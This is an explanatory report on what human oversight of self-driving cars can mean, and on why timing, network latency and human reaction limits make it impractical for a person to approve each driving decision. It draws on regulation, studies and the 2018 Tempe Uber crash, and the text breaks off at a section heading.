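# Human oversight requirements for automated driving, and why people cannot review each driving decision

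## What does a self-driving car decide, and what counts as human oversight of it?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving, within stated conditions and without a person watching the road. Human oversight is a looser idea, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their own judgment, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. The definition explicitly covers autonomous vehicles. It also covers a radiologist who corrects a computer's reading of a scan and a compliance officer who orders a model to be retrained, though the two do different work at very different speeds.

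Laws on artificial intelligence now often require human oversight. For a self-driving car, the meaning of that requirement depends on which of the car's decisions a person must oversee and when.

### One left turn

Suppose a passenger asks a driverless taxi to go to the railway station in a country that drives on the right, and the route includes a left turn across oncoming traffic. Saying that the car "decides" is shorthand for its software selecting one action when it could have selected another.

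The passenger's choice to go to the station is a strategic decision. Near the junction, the ADS moves into the turning lane, signals, and tracks the oncoming cars until it finds a gap long enough to turn through. Accepting that gap is a tactical decision. That decision is valid only briefly, because an oncoming car travelling at 54 km/h covers the last 60 metres to the crossing point in four seconds. Once the turn has begun, the ADS makes operational decisions, continuously adjusting steering and speed and braking if a pedestrian steps out on the far side.

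The three kinds go back to John Michon's work in 1985. *Modeling Driver Behavior* (Salvucci, 2006) describes Michon's operational processes as handling the controls for stable driving and his tactical processes as keeping interactions with other vehicles safe. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) gives operational control a time scale of milliseconds to seconds, tactical manoeuvres seconds to minutes, and navigation minutes to hours. The European Commission wrote a similar scheme into law in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), with operational functions working over milliseconds and tactical functions over seconds. The regulation lists "gap acceptance" among the tactical functions.

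The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. Merat and colleagues point out that responding to other road users can be almost continuous in heavy traffic and rare on an empty straight road, and that what happens at one level changes the problem at the next. In the left turn, an operational decision to brake for the pedestrian halfway round would undo the tactical decision to turn, because the taxi would then be in the path of a car that was far enough away only if the taxi kept moving.

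The software does not have to follow this division. Some newer systems are "end-to-end", meaning that a single AI model performs the entire task from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan raised these systems with a UN working group in October 2026 and listed limited visibility into their decision-making among the concerns. A reviewer who wanted to inspect how such a system accepted the gap might find no separate step for that decision.

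Engineers refer to the operational and tactical work together as the dynamic driving task. It consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. Choosing a destination falls outside it, so a taxi passenger who decides where the car goes takes no part in driving it.

### Who must watch, and who must act when the system fails?

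The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels are better read as a description of what the car decides and what counts as human oversight of it than as a scale of how clever the car is, which is how people often read them.

At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 a system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so the person in the seat remains the driver and must watch the road throughout and take over immediately if something goes wrong. The United Nations rules on "driver control assistance systems" treat them as Level 2.

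A driving system counts as an ADS from Level 3 up. At Level 3, nobody has to watch the road while the ADS drives, but a person in the vehicle, called the fallback user, must take over when the system issues a request known as a transition demand. According to the joint ISO and SAE edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after that request. At Level 4, nobody has to watch the road or take over, because the ADS must handle its own failures. Level 5 is the same, but with no limit on where or when the system can drive.

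These limits make up the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that engineers designed an ADS to handle. The left turn might be within a taxi's domain on a dry afternoon but outside it in heavy snow. When the vehicle leaves its domain, as when a sensor breaks, either a person takes over or the vehicle goes to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash.

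A vehicle in a "minimal risk condition" is not necessarily safe. Under the ISO and SAE text, a Level 4 vehicle may pull onto the shoulder and park, or it may stop in its path, depending on what has failed and where. The difference matters a good deal for a taxi halfway through a left turn. The 2026 UN rules on automated driving use the more modest phrase "mitigated risk condition", and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a May amendment that changes one remaining table to match. In September the United Kingdom was still circulating questions about how to define the term.

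A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on a city street and Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam. The level describes the role a person is supposed to play. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A lawmaker can therefore tell from "Level 2" that the driver should be watching the road, but needs evidence of how people drive to know whether they do.

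SAE also leaves automatic emergency braking out of the scheme, because it intervenes only briefly and does not change the driver's role. These systems were braking without anyone's approval well before cars could drive themselves.

Even specialists can mislabel Level 3. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* calls it "supervised autonomy", which does not match the standard. *Do you trust me?*, a study of how drivers respond to automated evasive manoeuvres, correctly calls it "unsupervised automation".

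### When the person acts

The levels sort systems by what the human inside the car has to do. They barely cover people elsewhere, such as a remote assistant, a safety engineer or an official who can take a fleet off the road. A classification that includes these people has to start from when each person acts.

| Form of oversight | When the person acts | In the left turn | If the person does nothing |
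|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the action | Confirms "turn now" | The car waits |
| Veto | In a short window after the ADS announces the action | Cancels the turn | The car turns |
| Supervision | At any moment, unprompted | Sees a misjudged gap and brakes | The car turns |
| Advice on request | When the ADS asks | Explains that the truck blocking the lane has broken down | The ADS waits or finds its own way |
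| Review afterwards | Hours or weeks later | Studies the recording and corrects the software | Later turns go the same way |
| Control of the whole system | Before deployment and throughout service | Excludes this junction from the operational design domain | The existing permission stands |

Approval and veto are both forms of per-decision review, in which a person judges an individual action before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the two differ in kind. An action that needs approval doesn't happen until someone approves it, whereas an action subject to veto goes ahead unless someone stops it. The last column of the table shows what happens when the reviewer is slow. A taxi that needs approval to turn waits and holds up the traffic behind it, while a taxi subject only to veto makes the turn before the reviewer can stop it.

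Approval is easiest when the car is stopped. The European Commission's 2022 regulation allows an operator, on board or remote, to confirm a manoeuvre that the automated driving system proposes "while the vehicle is at standstill". A taxi stopped at the line meets that condition, but the oncoming cars are still moving, and the gap that the operator approves may have closed by the time the approval arrives.

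Under supervision, a person monitors the system and can intervene, but doesn't approve or reject each decision. Most of the time a good supervisor does nothing. According to Baum and Laux, this inaction doesn't affect a turn that goes well, but it does mean that the supervisor would have intervened in a bad one, provided that they were paying attention and could have acted in time. Classifying oversight as supervision doesn't establish whether people can meet those two conditions, which is a question about human performance.

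The fallback user at Level 3 does not fit neatly into any row. Like an adviser, this person acts on request, but then takes over the driving, and has no duty to monitor anything before the request comes. Gaube and colleagues would still count this role as oversight. They think oversight can be effective in three ways, and "handover" is the least demanding, below catching errors and a partnership in which human and machine together outperform either alone.

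Advice on request mostly comes from people working remotely. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere supplies information while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. This makes them a driver, and latency, the delay in sending data between vehicle and operator, affects every movement. The terms are also unsettled. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that the UN working group sort its terms into four categories: these two, plus remote fleet management, in which people observe the vehicles without driving them, and remote termination, in which they disable an automated feature until someone lifts the order.

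The last two rows of the table describe oversight that cannot change the turn in progress. Reviewing a recording can change only later turns. Control of the whole system, or system-level oversight, means that people approve, monitor, restrict or withdraw the driving system itself. Its main instruments are type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle design before sale, and the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking, which happens too quickly for anyone to correct, although a person can still set the thresholds that trigger it. They count setting the thresholds as human involvement, and not merely as design, only if people can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the settings.

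### In the loop, on the loop

Much of the literature on oversight describes a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". The image probably comes from control engineering, where a system repeatedly measures its state and corrects itself. Merat and colleagues trace an early use to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control, which described how the controller "could be left out of the loop". Several fields have since adopted the phrase separately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes its use in aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, from its use in weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, where people's input helps to train the model.

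Definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" conflict. For Baum and Laux, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person, and on the loop if it runs by default but the person can change or stop it. Merat and colleagues, who study drivers, define being in the loop as physically controlling the car while monitoring the situation, and being on the loop as monitoring without physical control. The European Union's expert group on AI, whose wording *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, described in-the-loop oversight as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and said this is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It used "on the loop" to mean intervening during the design cycle and monitoring the system in operation.

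Suppose a person in the taxi watches the road, keeps their hands in their lap, and taps a screen to approve each turn. Baum and Laux would place this person in the loop, while Merat and colleagues would place them on it. If the person could instead veto each turn, they would be on the loop for Baum and Laux but arguably in it for the expert group. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses both phrases for real-time oversight but then extends the loop to cover design, deployment and governance, so almost anyone who works on the system is in or on it. Stating when the person acts, and what the car does if they don't respond, describes their role more clearly than either phrase.

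### What a statute leaves open

A law that requires "human oversight" without defining it could mean any row of the table, and the rows require very different amounts of labour. Suppose a company runs a thousand taxis. Approving every gap requires someone free to answer at each moment for each moving car. Supervision requires about as many people, all of them attentive, unless one person can safely watch several vehicles. The number of remote assistants depends on how often the cars request help. Approving the design takes roughly the same work for a thousand cars as for ten, but the work of monitoring them in service grows with the fleet.

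Existing European law describes two kinds of human oversight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux note that readers widely take this to require a human inside the decision process. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux read as requiring someone outside the process who is prepared and able to correct it. They think the second arrangement can protect people better, because a person can formally satisfy the first by clicking "approve" on everything without overseeing any of it. Gaube and colleagues worry more about the person in that role, and warn that badly designed oversight can leave them responsible for preventing harm without any real power to prevent it.

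## Why can nobody approve each driving decision in time?

Approving a car's actions one by one takes several steps, and the car keeps moving during all of them. The ADS has to detect something and propose an action, and the reviewer has to see what is going on and choose before the brakes start to slow the car. These steps are necessary even if the reviewer sits in the car. If the reviewer works remotely, the proposal and camera images also have to travel to the reviewer, and the answer has to travel back.

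These steps make up a time budget. The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers during the delay plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Tyres, brakes and the road surface determine the deceleration. Review adds to the delay.

### A pedestrian 25 metres ahead

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead and stays there. If the car holds its speed until the brakes come on and then slows at a constant 7 m/s², as it might on a dry road, it needs 13.8 metres to brake to a stop. It covers the other 11.2 metres in about 0.8 seconds, so everything that happens before the brakes come on has to fit into that time for the car to stop before it reaches the pedestrian.

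An ADS that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops the car after 18 metres, 7 metres short of the pedestrian. If a remote reviewer had to approve the braking, they might take 1.0 second to perceive the situation and choose, and the network round trip might add 0.3 seconds. The car would then start braking at about the point where the unreviewed car would have stopped, and would hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. Adding 0.3 seconds for the ADS to detect the pedestrian and request approval raises the impact speed to about 45 km/h.

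### Is one second fair to the reviewer?

Published reaction times differ, partly because researchers time different things. In earlier studies pooled in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, mental processing alone took 0.45 seconds on average, before the foot moved. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* reports that experts who reconstruct accidents use 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for a braking reaction. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis* gives a higher average of 1.25 to 1.5 seconds, as well as the 2.5 seconds that American road designers assume as a safety margin. One second is therefore a reasonable figure for an attentive driver, but a reviewer who was looking at something else when the request came in may take longer.

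A reviewer could press a button, which is much faster than moving a foot to a pedal. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), a paper on driverless racing, cites button-press reactions of about 330 milliseconds for elite racing drivers and 370 for other people, compared with 600 to 700 for typical reactions while driving. With a 0.3-second round trip, a 370-millisecond press would barely save the pedestrian if the ADS needed no time of its own. With the ADS's 0.3 seconds added, the car hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h.

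The button-press figure also comes from a task in which people respond to a signal without judging whether they should. A reviewer can be nearly that fast by pressing "approve" as soon as the light comes on, but only by approving everything without taking the time to look at the road.

A better objection is that good drivers act before an emergency begins. They see a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb and slow down early. Some evidence for this comes from a test of the model driver that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses as a benchmark. The model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested it on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. The model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed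 in three cases where they had not. The sample favours the humans because it left out distracted drivers and actual crashes. Still, the results suggest that a model with a fixed reaction time underestimates an attentive driver.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no clear moment at which to "start the clock" on a driver's response, because the evidence that something is wrong builds up gradually. For someone who approves proposals, however, the clock starts when the proposal arrives. A reviewer who watches the road continuously and acts on their own suspicions is supervising, and the law would have to require that they have a brake pedal instead of an "approve" button.

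### How fast are the machine and the network?

The 0.3 seconds allowed for the ADS is longer than its typical reaction time. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, put typical ADS reactions below 150 milliseconds, against 700 to 1,500 for human drivers. They also measured the computing delay in Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, at 74 milliseconds on average and 203 at worst. Sensor timing adds to this delay. If a hazard appears just after a sensor reading, it goes undetected until the next one, which can take up to 100 milliseconds with a laser scanner working ten times a second. These worst cases add up to about 0.3 seconds, or more if the software needs several readings to recognise the hazard.

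Some driving software is slower. The test vehicle in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran DriveVA, a large driving model, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The median delay from sensor input to published plan was 1.5 seconds, and the vehicle missed the deadline in a fifth of its control steps. Software this slow has the same timing problem as a human reviewer, and having a person review its plans would lengthen the delay.

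Most figures for network latency come from the companies. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about the people who assist their cars remotely, including the average and worst-case latency. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, gives their answers. Average one-way latency ran from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility gave 100 to 140 milliseconds on average and 500 at worst, Nuro gave 200, and Zoox gave a worst case of 333. Motional's data took 300 milliseconds to reach the remote assistant but only 80 to come back, presumably because video contains much more data than a reply. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

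Waymo runs the largest of these robotaxi services. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. The American figure gives the 0.3-second round trip in the example. With the overseas figure, the car travels almost 3 metres further before it brakes. If May Mobility's worst case applied in both directions, the network alone would add a full second of delay, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

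These figures show how much delay a rule requiring remote approval would add before the reviewer began to think. They aren't evidence that these companies' services are unsafe, because the companies don't ask anyone to approve emergency braking. Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the car and don't watch it continuously, and the ADS can reject their advice. Markey's office notes that no research or federal standard establishes how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous.

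### Where does review become possible?

The table applies the braking assumptions used for 50 km/h and 25 metres to other speeds and distances. It shows how much time each combination leaves for detecting, sending, deciding and replying.

| Speed | Pedestrian at 15 m | Pedestrian at 25 m | Pedestrian at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2.3 s | 4.1 s | 6.8 s |
| 30 km/h | 1.2 s | 2.4 s | 4.2 s |
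| 40 km/h | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | 2.8 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.1 s | 0.8 s | 1.9 s |
| 60 km/h | Cannot stop | 0.3 s | 1.2 s |

A remote reviewer who needs 1.3 seconds in total could save the pedestrian at 25 metres if the car were travelling at 42 km/h or less. At 50 km/h, the pedestrian would have to be at least 32 metres away. The ADS can also run out of time, for example when the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the pedestrian is 15 metres away. In that case, the car could have avoided the collision only by driving more slowly beforehand.

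Some sudden events leave time for review in theory, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will. A rule that a person must approve all braking therefore has to work for a pedestrian 15 metres away as well as one 40 metres away. Liu and colleagues estimated how much delay particular situations allow by holding back the car's commands a little longer each time until it crashed. A car following 10 metres behind another at 35 km/h could tolerate a delay of 411 milliseconds when the car in front braked suddenly. When someone emerged from behind an obstruction 3.9 metres ahead of a car doing 25 km/h, the limit was 160 milliseconds. No reviewer could meet either limit over a network connection with a 0.3-second delay.

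The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires an ADS to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in front of it at a closing speed of 50 km/h if the collision is at least 1.41 seconds away. This limit assumes that the ADS starts emergency braking within 0.1 seconds and reaches full braking of 6 m/s² 0.3 seconds later. If braking had to wait for 1.3 seconds of review, the ADS would need about 2.7 seconds to avoid the collision. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Even a reviewer who used all 0.72 seconds could still be more than half a second late.

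The regulation also limits left turns across traffic. In dense traffic, an ADS may turn only if the oncoming driver could react in 1.5 seconds and then slow at no more than 3 m/s². For an oncoming car at 54 km/h, this requires a gap of at least four seconds, which is exactly the gap the taxi found at its junction. If a person takes 1.3 seconds to approve the turn, only 2.7 seconds of the gap remain, and the turn is no longer allowed.

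### What happens to driving when every command arrives late?

*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how delays affect driving software that normally makes a new plan every tenth of a second. The delays were meant to represent a slow computer, but waiting for a person's approval would hold up commands in a similar way. In a simulator, each command took effect only after a fixed delay. Until then, the car kept its previous steering, throttle and brake settings, and the software did not plan again. The car completed 372 of 660 test routes with no added delay, 344 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 110 with 500 milliseconds, and 6 with a full second.

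The one-second condition roughly matches the delay a quick human reviewer would impose, with one decision a second, each a second old. The result should be read with caution, because the software completed only 56% of the routes at its best and its developers had built it for fast decisions. Software designed for slow approvals could drive more slowly and keep larger gaps. But other software also performs much worse with delays even shorter than a second. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), simulated cars completed at least 92% of their routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, and at most 8% with 200.

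Experiments on remote driving show that human drivers tolerate delay somewhat better. In 2019 Stefan Neumeier and colleagues compared delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds in a simulator. The 150-millisecond delay made no significant difference. At 300 milliseconds people drove clearly worse in hard tasks, such as steering between pylons, but often coped in simple or slow ones. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), a study of a remotely operated mobile robot, also found the first significant loss of speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

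The newest of these driving experiments, *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), found less. It had 25 people drive remotely in a simulator with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay. The longer delay led to more steering corrections and higher heart rates, but didn't change speed significantly. The estimated crash rate more than doubled, but there were so few crashes that the true effect could have been anything from a modest fall to a more than sevenfold rise. The equipment itself had a delay of 413 milliseconds, so even the shorter total delay was longer than Neumeier's longest. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a fast connection is safe, and more about how people manage on a slow one.

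Tests on real networks suggest that remote driving is safe only at low speeds. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), signals took about 100 milliseconds to travel from the operators to the vehicle and 300 to return. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the steering of a remotely driven vehicle lagged by up to 750 milliseconds, and the researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h.

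A remote driver can adapt to a delay by steering a little early and correcting often, but someone who approves proposals one at a time cannot, because the situation has already changed by the time each answer arrives.

### What counts as one decision?

Driving is continuous control, with no natural point where one decision ends and the next begins. A rule that a person must approve each decision is therefore hard to apply, because it requires decisions that can be counted. Even tactical decisions are hard to separate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, a March 2026 amendment, defines a tactical function as including whether to overtake, when to start and how fast to go, so one overtaking manoeuvre contains several decisions.

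Counting each of the software's plans as a decision gives a definite number, but one far too large for people to review. The software that Wang and colleagues tested makes ten plans a second, or 36,000 an hour. If each review took one second, a single car would need ten people reviewing at all times. Most plans would look almost the same as the one before. Each plan also covers some distance ahead, but the software replaces it a tenth of a second later, so the car would never carry out most of what the reviewer approved.

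Counting each whole manoeuvre as one decision is more practical. A person might approve "turn left", for example. If the car then brakes for a pedestrian halfway through the turn, the braking is either part of the approved manoeuvre, and nobody reviewed it, or a new decision that needs its own approval, which there is no time to get. How much the person reviews therefore depends on what the law counts as one decision.

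### Context, vetoes and waiting

A reviewer also needs to know more than what the car proposes to do. Braking is a good idea if a child is running into the road, but a bad one if the sensors have mistaken a plastic bag for a child and a lorry is close behind. The reviewer needs to see the road ahead and behind, and to know how fast everything is moving. Someone who has not been watching the road has to take all this in before deciding.

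People can get the context wrong even when they aren't approving an emergency stop. According to Markey's office, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, which is illegal, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office asks whether the assistant was looking at outdated pictures, but it doesn't have the answer. Even with full context, a reviewer who only approves or refuses proposed decisions can't help if the ADS fails to detect the pedestrian, because it won't propose a decision to review.

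Replacing approval with a veto doesn't help. If the car waits to see whether anyone objects, the wait uses up some of the same 0.8 seconds. If it brakes at once and the veto arrives 1.3 seconds later, the car has already slowed from 50 km/h to about 17 km/h. If the braking was a mistake, the lorry behind might already have hit the car.

The car also cannot do nothing while it waits for an answer, because at 50 km/h it travels another 14 metres every second. It could slow down, but then it has started braking without approval, and the reviewer is deciding only whether it should keep braking. Stopping also has risks, which is why the 2022 regulation requires a vehicle that cannot continue driving to stop "in the safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic". The car would then have to choose that place, which is another driving decision.

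### Three ways around the problem

Faster networks would not solve the problem, because the reviewer also needs time to decide. Even with an instantaneous connection, the reviewer would take one second, and the car would still hit the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. Much of the delay in sending pictures also arises outside the network. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues measured 413 milliseconds in a video system running on a single workstation. A safety rule also has to allow for the longest network delays, not just the average. Research discussed in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found that the longest delays vary considerably on commercial 5G networks.

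Approving plans in advance is more promising, because the person doesn't have to respond urgently. Under the United Nations rules on driver assistance, for instance, a driver can already confirm some manoeuvres before the system carries them out. Some engineering evidence also suggests that slow decisions can be combined with fast control. The driving software in *Beyond Planning* (2026) normally runs 20 times a second. When the researchers cut its perception to five readings a second and held each command until the next reading, its driving performance collapsed. It drove about as well as before once a separate fast process kept correcting the steering and speed between readings. A person could similarly make a decision every few seconds or minutes while a fast process controls the car.

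A person who approves a manoeuvre in advance, however, is approving an instruction, such as "Turn left when there is a gap of at least four seconds", and the ADS decides whether a particular gap meets it. Advance approval can cover the purpose of a manoeuvre and the limits on it, but the ADS has to judge when to go and be free to abandon the plan when a pedestrian appears.

The last option is to review only slow or stationary manoeuvres. At 20 km/h, a car with a 1.3-second reviewer stops in 9.4 metres, and at 10 km/h in 4.2. A stationary car covers no distance while it waits, so a remote person can take half a minute to decide whether it should drive around a broken-down lorry, provided that it isn't blocking an ambulance. Low speed alone isn't enough. The Commission caps automated valet parking, where a car parks itself, at 30 km/h, but a car at that speed needs nearly 16 metres to stop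 with the reviewer's delay and about 7.5 with the ADS's. A child can step out from between parked cars much closer than that. So even in a car park, a person could approve the choice of parking space but would have to leave emergency braking to the car.

The time-budget argument therefore applies only to urgent decisions. A person can approve an action if the situation will stay much the same until the answer arrives and the car can wait safely. Decisions about whether to set off, which route to take and whether to move again after a crash can meet both conditions. A car travelling at 50 km/h cannot wait for approval to brake for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. If a law required that approval, the car would have to drive more slowly to avoid a collision.

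## Can a person watching from the driver's seat step in when needed?

A person in the driver's seat can brake without waiting for the car to propose an action or relying on a network connection. They can brake early, but only if they are looking at the road and understand what they see.

The law requires the driver of a car with driver assistance to watch the road the whole time, and the same goes for a test driver in a vehicle with a prototype automated driving system (ADS). The fallback user of a Level 3 car may look away until the ADS issues a transition demand. The difficulty for those who must watch is staying alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, while the fallback user has to return to driving from another activity, such as watching a film.

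### Why watching is harder than driving

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, including noticing when the automation fails. Operators who rarely do the task by hand lose skill at it, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens and the task is hardest. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened.

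Drivers may also stop watching because they trust the system too much. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviews research on this in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers have found "automation complacency", meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so they tend to monitor a more reliable system less attentively.

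Even a driver who keeps looking at the road can lose situation awareness, which is up-to-date knowledge of what is nearby and what it is about to do. Because a driver who is only watching doesn't need this knowledge to steer, they can see a cyclist on the right without taking it in. When the car suddenly needs help, they have to work out the situation before they can choose what to do.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

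On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own ADS, was travelling at about 72 km/h with one test driver on board. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | What the ADS did | What the test driver did |
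|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Still looking down |
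| 1.5 | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking | Still looking down |
| 1.0 | Still suppressing braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver steered | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed before the impact mostly because the ADS was already planning a right turn.

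The ADS detected Herzberg early enough but didn't predict her path. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no known direction of travel.

Uber suppressed the braking deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the ADS detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the driver could take over. It did not alert the driver when this delay began. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the ADS would only sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber thus left the most urgent decision to the driver, who had about as much time as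 the remote reviewer in the 50 km/h example.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had immediately started braking at 7 m/s², the most Uber allowed, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h. The actual speed would have been higher because brakes take time to reach full force. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own ADS was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

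An attentive driver could probably also have avoided the collision. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. She was 74 metres ahead under street lighting when the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

The driver, whom Arizona later prosecuted, was streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. This may have been plain misconduct that reveals little about conscientious supervisors. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". We cannot tell from one crash how much the job contributed to her behaviour.

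Other records suggest she was not unusual. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 test drivers who had broken its phone rules, although it checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took over within three seconds. She could respond to an alert, but nothing prompted her to look at the road before Herzberg was in front of the car.

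### How quickly can someone return to driving?

The fallback user does get an alert. The question is how long they then need, and most of the evidence comes from driving simulators.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers. According to the engineering publication Eureka Magazine, they tested 26 men and women aged 20 to 52 at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without another task. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and those with another task were slower and varied more. The researchers told designers to consider the whole range instead of the average, because about half of drivers would not be ready if a car allowed only the average time.

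The longest times may overstate the danger, because those drivers had no reason to hurry. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 studies and found that drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, and also if they had already done so earlier in the experiment. A visual task or a handheld device slowed them down. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Conditions with a longer average take-over time also had a wider spread, so the slowest drivers were further behind the average in those conditions.

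Practice may also make results in experiments look better than they would in ordinary driving. A participant who has just done one take-over expects another, whereas an owner might go months without a transition demand. The 129 studies supplied average times rather than individual ones. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in their slides on the work, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that some participants could have taken much longer than the averages and that "collisions are outliers" in the distribution.

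Drivers can also put a hand on the wheel well before they are driving well again. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues found that drivers with less warning reacted faster but drove worse afterwards, and that people coming back from automation performed worse than people who had been driving all along. In 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car travels at least 1.2 kilometres in that time. Counting a take-over as complete when someone touches the wheel therefore misses most of the recovery, although the drivers were not necessarily out of control for the whole distance.

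Liang (2025), at Delft University of Technology, reads the 2019 meta-analysis as showing that drivers with more time take over more slowly but perform better. Gold's experiment supports this, but the meta-analysis is weaker evidence that they perform better, since Martens and Zhang say that it examined take-over time and not quality. A separate meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, classifies distracting tasks by whether they are visual, auditory, motoric or mental. This distinction is useful for regulators because someone listening to a podcast can still look at the road, while someone holding a laptop has to put it down before taking over.

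### Ten seconds to take over

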